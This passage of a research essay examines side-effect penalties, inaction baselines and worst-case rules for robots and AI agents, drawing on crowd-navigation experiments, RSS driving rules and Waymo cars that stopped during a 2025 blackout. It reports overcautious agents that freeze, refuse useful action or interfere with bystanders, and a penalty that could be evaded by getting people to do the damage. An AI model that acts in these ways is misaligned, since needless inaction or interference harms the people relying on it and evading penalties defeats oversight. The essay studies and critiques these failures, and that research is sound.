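A third possibility is to compare the outcome with a world in which nobody ever deployed the robot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the value of that world as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. They point out that regret can't be used to separate the two, because a policy can fall short of the best and still do good. In the workshop example, returning the key has a regret of 2 both when nobody comes and when any entry disturbs someone, but it scores 8 in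 the first case and −1 in the second. If a world without the robot scores 0, only the second outcome is worse than having no robot.

Once people rely on a robot, one that does nothing today can leave them worse off than if it had never been deployed. Without a robot, the person in the workshop might have carried their own key. An earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), describes a coding agent for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps whatever value it gets from running the grid with its present staff, a level of performance the paper calls "useless but benign". That description is right while the staff still run the grid, but if they have handed the work over to the agent, its inaction could cause a blackout.

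The meaning of "doing nothing" may also be unclear. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna says that toy environments usually have a well-defined "no-op" action but the real world doesn't. For tasks like driving, Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline, though they add that designing one takes time and isn't always possible. Handing over to a mentor, as Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does, is also better than inaction on a highway, provided a mentor is ready to take over.

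Lindner and colleagues also describe how an inaction baseline can keep an agent from acting in an environment where small actions have large, unpredictable effects. Any action, even an ordinary movement, soon makes the world very different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, so every action gets a large penalty. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences.

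A worst-case rule would probably push the robot further towards doing nothing. In one conceivable model, the robot delays a pedestrian by one second and a car hits them. In another, the same delay saves them. If the two models are equally likely, the harm and the benefit cancel out in an average, but maximin counts only the harm. An inaction baseline also gives no penalty for failing to delay the pedestrian, even in the model where the delay would save them. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two particular sequences of events, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did this.

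### When the penalty covers what other people do

Penalties can also make a robot interfere with other people. Suppose Ana needs the workshop key this evening and will lose 20 without it. Ben may borrow it this afternoon and not bring it back. The robot can do its job and either leave the key on the hook (task reward 8) or lock it away until evening (task reward 7). If the robot locks the key away, Ben loses 3 if he wants it.

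| Action | Ben stays away, either baseline | Ben wants the key, starting state as baseline | Ben wants the key, inaction as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the key on the hook | 8 | −12 | 8 |
| Lock the key away | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −20 | 0 |

As in the sushi restaurant, the starting-state baseline makes the robot responsible for what other people do. Doing nothing is now the worst option, so a robot using either maximin or minimax regret interferes with Ben by locking the key away, however unlikely he is to come. A robot that averages over the possibilities locks it away only if it thinks the chance that Ben wants the key is above 1/17, or about 6%.

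AI safety researchers call this clinginess. It came up in the discussion of Turner's *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting* (2018), which proposed a list of permitted changes and a penalty for all others. One commenter considered clinginess the most damning flaw because a safeguard shouldn't spoil an agent that already has good aims. Another suggested an inaction baseline, which solves the problem in the table because the robot then leaves the key on the hook.

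Turner replied that a simple inaction baseline isn't enough, because people react to what the agent does. In Turner's example, sick people will die unless the agent cures them. Once cured, they break things that would otherwise have stayed intact, and the agent is penalized for the breakages. The plan with the smallest penalty is to cure everyone and then keep them in stasis. In a milder version from the workshop, Ben can reach the key only because the robot unlocked the door, so the robot is again penalized for Ana's loss and again has a reason to lock the key away. Turner's diagnosis was that the penalty overlooks restrictions on people's freedom, which are themselves side effects. A designer could exempt everything people do in response to the robot, but then the robot could avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage.

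In the AXRP interview, Krakovna tests for this kind of interference by asking whether an agent with no task reward would do nothing. The starting-state penalty fails this test because a robot with no task could lose 20 by staying away but only 3 by going in to lock up the key. The inaction baseline passes because doing nothing always gets a penalty of zero, and no penalty can be lower. But that guaranteed zero also gives the robot a reason to stay idle, so a designer who uses this baseline to prevent interference encourages inaction too.

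Krakovna says the test is harder to apply when chance is involved. If a person has a 10% chance of coming in to eat some sushi, the robot should leave it for them if they come and shouldn't destroy it if they don't. A baseline that averages over the two cases blurs this distinction. A set of plausible models handles it better if each model specifies whether the person comes, since the robot then compares acting with not acting within a single model.

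### Whether an idle agent is an acceptable failure

Schimpf and Fluri (2022), in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that a usable method must allow some large effects. They say that current methods can't tell good large effects from bad ones and so block every large effect that the reward doesn't explicitly encourage, and that nobody can list every exception in advance. Their main example is an AI that has to stop the development of dangerous rivals. The same argument applies to a robot that has to break a window to get someone out of a fire.

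A commenter on Turner's post made the related objection that some tasks, such as making money or winning a war, can't be done without many side effects. An agent needs a detailed model of what people value to do these tasks safely, and with that model it shouldn't need a separate penalty. Turner answered that the penalty is a backup in case the model is wrong. I find no reply there to the problem that this backup stops the agent whenever a task is large.

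A commenter on Schimpf and Fluri's post took the opposing view. When a task seems to require a large side effect, the commenter argued, a safe agent might stop and report the conflict to a supervisor, who can then allow that effect explicitly. The reply was that almost every decision involves some conflict, if only because doing one thing means not doing another, so the supervisor would end up making nearly all the decisions. The commenter then suggested that the agent could learn to predict the supervisor's rulings and act alone when it was confident enough. The second reply was that a confidence threshold is hard to set, because an agent's confidence in any one action depends on how many options it has.

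Stopping is a reasonable way to fail if somebody soon notices and nobody depends on the agent in the meantime. A set of plausible models helps here, because the robot can report which model blocked which action, and the user can judge whether the bystander it describes is likely to exist. But a set of 50 or 100 models would block so many actions that the user might stop reading the reports. A robot that never works can also leave bystanders worse off, because its user has good reason to turn the penalty off or buy a robot without one.

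### What the remedies give up

A designer can remove models from the set, cap the harm in any model, or lower the penalty weight. The table shows the effect of each change in the workshop, starting from M1–M4 with inaction as the baseline.

| Change | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | do nothing | do nothing |
| Remove M4 | do nothing | return the key |
| Remove M3 and M4 | return the key | return the key |
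| Cap every harm at 15 | do nothing | return the key |
| Lower the weight to 0.15 | do nothing | keep the key |
| Lower the weight to 0.05 | keep the key | keep the key |

Trimming works best here, but it gives up the guarantee for any bystander whose model the designer removes. If M4 is true, returning the key scores −92. A simple cut-off on each model's probability can also remove a large total probability. If the set contains 40 different objectors, each with a probability of 0.5%, a designer who drops every model below 1% dismisses a 20% chance that one of them exists. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this because its cut-off applies to total probability, and CVaR avoids it because it doesn't remove any models.

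A cap keeps everyone in the set but treats all harms above it as equal. In the workshop, any cap between 6 and 18 points makes the minimax-regret robot return the key. No cap makes the maximin robot return it. That robot switches from doing nothing to keeping the key once the cap falls below 10. The cap also removes the limit on real harm. With a weight of 1, any job worth more than the cap beats doing nothing under every model, even if it ruins somebody's life.

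Lowering the weight is the weakest option here. Under maximin, doing nothing scores highest once the weight exceeds the largest ratio of task reward to worst-case harm among the other policies. With M1–M3, the largest ratio is 8/9, for returning the key. Adding M4 lowers it to 1/10, for keeping the key. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general result of this kind. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every action except the baseline has some penalty, the agent always takes the baseline action above a certain finite weight.

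With M4 in the set, no weight makes either rule return the key, so lowering the weight in smaller steps doesn't prevent the jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour that Lindner and colleagues warned about. The maximin robot starts keeping the key when the weight falls below 0.1, and the minimax-regret robot when it falls below 0.2.

Overman and Bayati let the agent's record set the weight:

next weight = current weight + step size × (observed loss − target loss)

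The loss is between 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 0.05, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one step with a loss of 1. The long-run average loss then stays at or below the target, whatever situations the agent meets. The agent can't stay idle forever, because idleness causes no loss and the weight keeps falling until the agent acts.

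The drawback is that the agent learns from losses that bystanders suffer, and somebody has to observe those losses. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Their guarantee also assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss. If the baseline is doing nothing and somebody is locked in the workshop, every hour they spend there counts as a loss, which raises the weight and gives the robot more reason to stay out.

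## Cautious planning around people in robots and automated vehicles

Robots and automated cars already move among strangers, so they provide the best physical evidence on whether caution stops an agent from doing anything useful. The evidence concerns collisions and blocked paths more than bystanders' wider goals, such as finding a key on its hook. Because nearly everyone wants to avoid a collision, engineers can mostly focus on predicting where people will go rather than what they want. Few of these machines strictly use maximin or minimax regret, but their designers must also choose which human behaviour to guard against.

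### The freezing robot problem

A mobile robot in a crowd predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that stays clear of them all. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complicated that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Growing uncertainty is the obvious suspect. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis, shows how it builds up in a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects:

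Σ(t + 1) = A × Σ(t) × Aᵀ + Q

Σ describes the uncertainty about a person's position and speed, A carries it forward one step, and Q adds the person's unpredictable changes of speed. A new observation would shrink Σ, but the robot can't observe the future, so its uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. Suppose its estimate of a person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. Even if Q is zero, the 95% interval for the person's sideways position five seconds ahead is about 6 metres wide, so one pedestrian seems to fill the whole width of a 3-metre corridor.

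Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person more accurately, or put a cap on the uncertainty. This helps in a sparse crowd. Trautman shows that it can't work in general by supposing that the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk. If f is the robot's path and z₁ to zₙ are the true paths of n people, the expected cost of f is simply

J = c(f, z₁, …, zₙ)

where c adds up the length of the path and the penalties for collisions. Each extra person takes up space and never frees any, so the lowest achievable cost rises with n until no clear path remains. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading each person over more of the room, but it isn't needed. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can leave no gap for the robot, however well it predicts them.

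The planner in this argument minimises an average cost, so freezing isn't unique to worst-case rules. A maximin planner that guarded against every path a person might take would run out of room sooner.

The mistake is to assume that people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does. In real crowds, people make room for each other. A robot could instead assume that everybody will get out of its way, but Trautman rejects this because the robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His planner treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate prediction for each path, including the robot's own, and multiplies them together. For every pair of agents at every moment, it then multiplies the result by

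1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much space they tend to keep, and α is just below 1. If α is 0.99, two agents in the same spot contribute a factor of 0.01, while two agents far apart contribute a factor close to 1. Combinations in which the paths bend around each other therefore become the most probable. The robot finds the most probable combination, follows its own part of it, and recalculates about ten times a second. If somebody keeps walking straight at it, the new observations outweigh the expectation that the person will yield, and the robot goes round.

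### What happened in the dining hall

Trautman tested several planners in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy lunch hours. The robot had to travel 6 metres across the hall at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Trautman walked a few metres from the robot and pressed an emergency stop if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and a collision seemed imminent. A run that ended this way counted as unsafe.

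| Planner | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that people ignore the robot | 80 of 126 (63%) | 63% |
| Assumes mutual accommodation, with simpler predictions of each person | 25 of 89 (28%) | about 42% |
| Assumes mutual accommodation, with detailed predictions of each person | 21 of 108 (19%) | about 32% |

The planner that ignored accommodation happened to face denser crowds, so the last column uses each planner's results at each density to estimate how it would have done with that same mix of crowds. On this rough calculation, modelling accommodation halves the rate of unsafe runs, compared with a cut of more than two thirds in the raw figures. Better individual predictions don't explain the improvement, because the planner with simpler predictions also did better than the one that ignored accommodation.

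That planner often failed because it avoided people too much, which made it less safe as well as less useful. It had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd, so it tended to creep along the walls, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them.

A simpler reactive planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed that kept the estimated chance of a collision below 30%, and stopped if no speed qualified. In dense crowds it froze, making almost no progress and in effect waiting for people to leave. Trautman recorded no runs for it at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. The best planner was nearly as quick as human operators using a remote control at most densities. But above about 0.8 people per square metre, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder, all five of its runs were unsafe.

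These results may be biased because Trautman both designed the accommodating planners and decided when to press the stop button, and his presence may have changed how people behaved. He tried to act the same way in every run, and the difference is probably too large for bias alone to explain. A more basic limitation for bystanders is that he measured collisions and the robot's travel time, but not how often people had to step aside. Someone on crutches may be unable to make room, and a blind person may not know that the robot's plan depends on it.

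Later researchers have mostly accepted this diagnosis. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats that a robot that doesn't anticipate cooperation will make highly evasive manoeuvres, even if it predicts each individual perfectly. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) take a more defensive approach in *Frozone*, where the robot predicts the zone in which it might freeze or get in people's way and steers around it. They report that this reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. The 2025 work on safety margins is also consistent with the diagnosis, since it accounts for people's reactions to the robot instead of treating their paths as fixed.

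A side-effect penalty can fail in the same way if every model in the plausible set describes a bystander who never adapts. If the person who needs the workshop key can ask the robot for it, a model in which they silently lose 20 points overstates the harm. Adding more models of people who never adapt would only make the robot more cautious. The robot needs a better model of how people respond, although relying on people to adapt leaves part of the work to them.

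### A limited worst case for driving

Cars need a firmer safety guarantee than a robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second, but they can't guard against everything other drivers could physically do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car with others on all sides cannot ensure that none of them hits it. This situation arises on any highway with more than two lanes, so a car that had to avoid it could never drive.

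Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at the automated driving company Mobileye, replaces the absolute worst case with a reasonable one. It draws on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under RSS, the car must allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers and never cause a crash itself.

For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

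d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula supposes that the front car suddenly brakes at its assumed limit B. The rear car accelerates at up to a until it responds, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term gives the distance the front car covers while it stops.

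Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The next table varies B and shows how many cars could use the lane if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Cars per hour in one lane |
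|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.2 | about 1,370 |
| 8 | 56.5 | about 1,180 |
| 10 | 61.5 | about 1,090 |
| No limit | 81.5 | about 840 |

If a car assumes no limit on how hard vehicles ahead can brake, it has to treat each of them as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic couldn't flow that way. Assuming a lower limit lets more cars through but makes it more likely that a vehicle will brake harder than the limit and break the safety guarantee. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has allowed for 8 m/s², the rear car may be 5 metres too close.

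An earlier proof shows that a car never hits the car in front if it starts to brake in time whenever the distance becomes unsafe, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than an assumed limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof that rules out collisions for this kind of movement along a lane. The computer check makes errors in the reasoning unlikely, but it can't show that real drivers stay within the assumed limits.

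Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explain why they don't rely on measured accident rates. They estimate that human driving carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour, and they want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a test to support that claim would take about 30 billion miles, and it would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. This is a practical version of the argument that nobody can check the probability of a sufficiently rare harm.

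One possible reading of "be careful" is that a car's actions should never affect other road users. To change lanes, the car would then need a gap so large that nobody else had to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this reading because the car would block traffic. Their objection is also a warning for designers of side-effect penalties, because the rule is close to a very heavy penalty with inaction as the baseline.

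### Who decides what is foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The engineering association IEEE addressed part of the problem in a 2022 standard, IEEE 2846. The standard lists the assumptions a safety model should include about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard they may brake or how long they may take to react. IEEE left the numerical limits to others.

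Engineers and officials therefore decide which behaviour counts as foreseeable, and people on the street have at most an indirect say. A limit based on typical adults could leave out a child who runs into the road or a wheelchair user who crosses more slowly than expected. Leaving them out may be defensible, but it should be explicit, because the guarantee then does not cover them.

RSS also leaves out every harm other than a collision. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim of RSS as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions, and those conditions concern the distances and movements of vehicles. A car that has stopped in a lane meets the safe-distance rule however long it stays there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want cars to drive usefully, but the distance formula doesn't count the delay to people stuck behind, or to a patient in an ambulance.

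### Tuning caution from observed losses

A robot can also adjust its caution as it goes, instead of relying on limits fixed in advance. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, propose the rule

λ(t + 1) = λ(t) + η × (ε − loss(t))

where λ sets how aggressively the robot acts, η is the step size and ε is the target loss. Each loss is between 0 and 1. This is Overman and Bayati's rule for the penalty weight with the sign reversed, because a higher λ means less caution.

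The guarantee needs some setting λ_safe that is cautious enough. If λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps must not exceed ε. Then, with a starting value λ₁ that isn't far below λ_safe, the following holds after any number of steps t that is at least K:

average loss ≤ ε + [ (λ₁ − λ_safe) / η + K ] / t

The proof sums the updates to λ, which shows that the total loss can exceed its target only to the extent that λ has fallen. λ can't fall far below λ_safe because losses there are low enough to push it up again. The guarantee doesn't require the robot to predict people correctly, or even that people behave consistently. This is an advantage over maximin and minimax regret, whose guarantees depend on the plausible set.

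In return, the guarantee covers only the average loss. Suppose ε is 0.05, K is 10 and (λ₁ − λ_safe)/η is also 10. After 1,000 steps, the average loss is at most 0.07, so the robot could have caused the maximum loss 70 times. If the maximum loss were a death, the guarantee would allow 70 deaths. An average is a more sensible target in another test, where a simulated factory robot picks items off a conveyor belt and is allowed to fail at 5% of its attempts, because each failure is small and the robot can try again.

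A target of zero wouldn't solve this. λ could then never rise, so the robot would never become bolder again, and the bound would still allow a total loss of 20 before the robot became cautious enough. The rule adjusts λ in response to harm that has already happened, so it can't guarantee preventing a single irreversible harm.

Lekeufack and colleagues also tested the method on recorded video of a busy pedestrian crossing point at Stanford University. A simulated robot had to get across, with a target of keeping its average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more. In this test, a higher λ means more caution.

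| Planner | Time to cross | Closest distance to a person | Average distance to the nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | yes |
| Avoids regions where people might be, with margins that adapt | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | yes, at all three settings |
| Adjusts caution with η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | yes |
| Adjusts caution with η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | no |
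| Always very cautious | never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | no |

The planner that adjusted its caution quickly was the best compromise. It avoided collisions at step sizes of 100 and 500 too, and crossed in about 17 seconds. The planner that was always very cautious got stuck far from the crowd. Sometimes the planner that avoided whole regions widened its margins after a wrong prediction about a person nowhere near its path, and then had no way through.

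However, every planner in the table met the target for average distance, including the one that ignored people and hit someone. With η = 50, the robot stayed 3.3 metres from the nearest person on average but still had a collision. The good results at higher step sizes therefore come from how quickly the robot reacted to people nearby, not from the long-run guarantee.

The test used a single scene, and the people in the video couldn't see the robot or make room for it. Lekeufack and colleagues note that pedestrians sometimes ran into the robot while it stood still. Real pedestrians would usually walk around it, so the test probably overestimates the risk of such collisions.

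As with Overman and Bayati's rule, somebody has to observe the loss. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which extends the method to several robots, requires that an agent can observe, after a delay, whether its predictions were right. A robot can measure its distance from a pedestrian a moment later, but it may never learn that somebody missed an appointment because it was in the way, and that harm can't change λ unless somebody reports it.

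### Driverless cars that stopped in the road

A blackout in San Francisco provided a clear case of caution harming others. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city's customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had hundreds of cars in the affected area. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

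Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks during its early operations "out of an abundance of caution". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections in one day, but so many requested confirmation at once that some had to wait, which added to the congestion.

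Waymo (2026) gave more detail in its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxis in the state. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the others.

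Caution therefore caused some of the stops, but not all of them. Waymo designed the cars to wait for an answer when they were unsure, and it says this is why some of them stood at dark intersections. It also says that the 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays and reactions to erratic drivers, and it doesn't count the stops caused by waiting separately. Caution is a plausible explanation, even though it is a flattering one for a company to give a regulator, especially as Waymo argued that the event called for no new rules. The mechanism is specific and fits the timing, and Waymo changed the confirmation system afterwards.

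These accounts don't suggest that the cars used a worst-case penalty. They followed a rule of asking first, which has a weakness when many agents share the same staff. One question normally takes little time, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one waits six minutes. Any team sized for ordinary days faces the same problem.

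The harm from stopping also grows with the number of cars, because drivers can easily get around one stationary taxi, but a group of them can close a street. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Assessing each car's stop separately can also underestimate the harm when several cars stop on the same street.

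Waymo's remedy was to give its cars better information. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there request fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. This should help in the next power cut, but an unfamiliar emergency could still make the whole fleet uncertain at once. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire. Waymo told the California regulator in January 2026 that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves during the power cut, but that it couldn't speculate about its cars' wider effect on their work.

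By July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had identified a "pattern of driverless AVs" interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the manufacturers, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) describes the problem as cars physically impeding emergency services. The pattern shows that stationary or badly placed cars can endanger people outside them, but it doesn't establish that caution was the reason. A car might block a fire engine because it is waiting for instructions, has misread the scene or has broken down.

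One incident that same month had a different cause. Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July because they had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A car with an empty battery looks much like one waiting for permission, so counts of stopped vehicles can't measure excessive caution unless somebody also records why each one stopped.

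The harm from stopped cars has to be weighed against the crashes that careful driving prevents. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. According to Waymo's own data, its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. These findings can both be true because crash statistics don't include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late. A penalty that counted only collisions would miss this harm too, and would give a car no incentive to move out of the ambulance's way.
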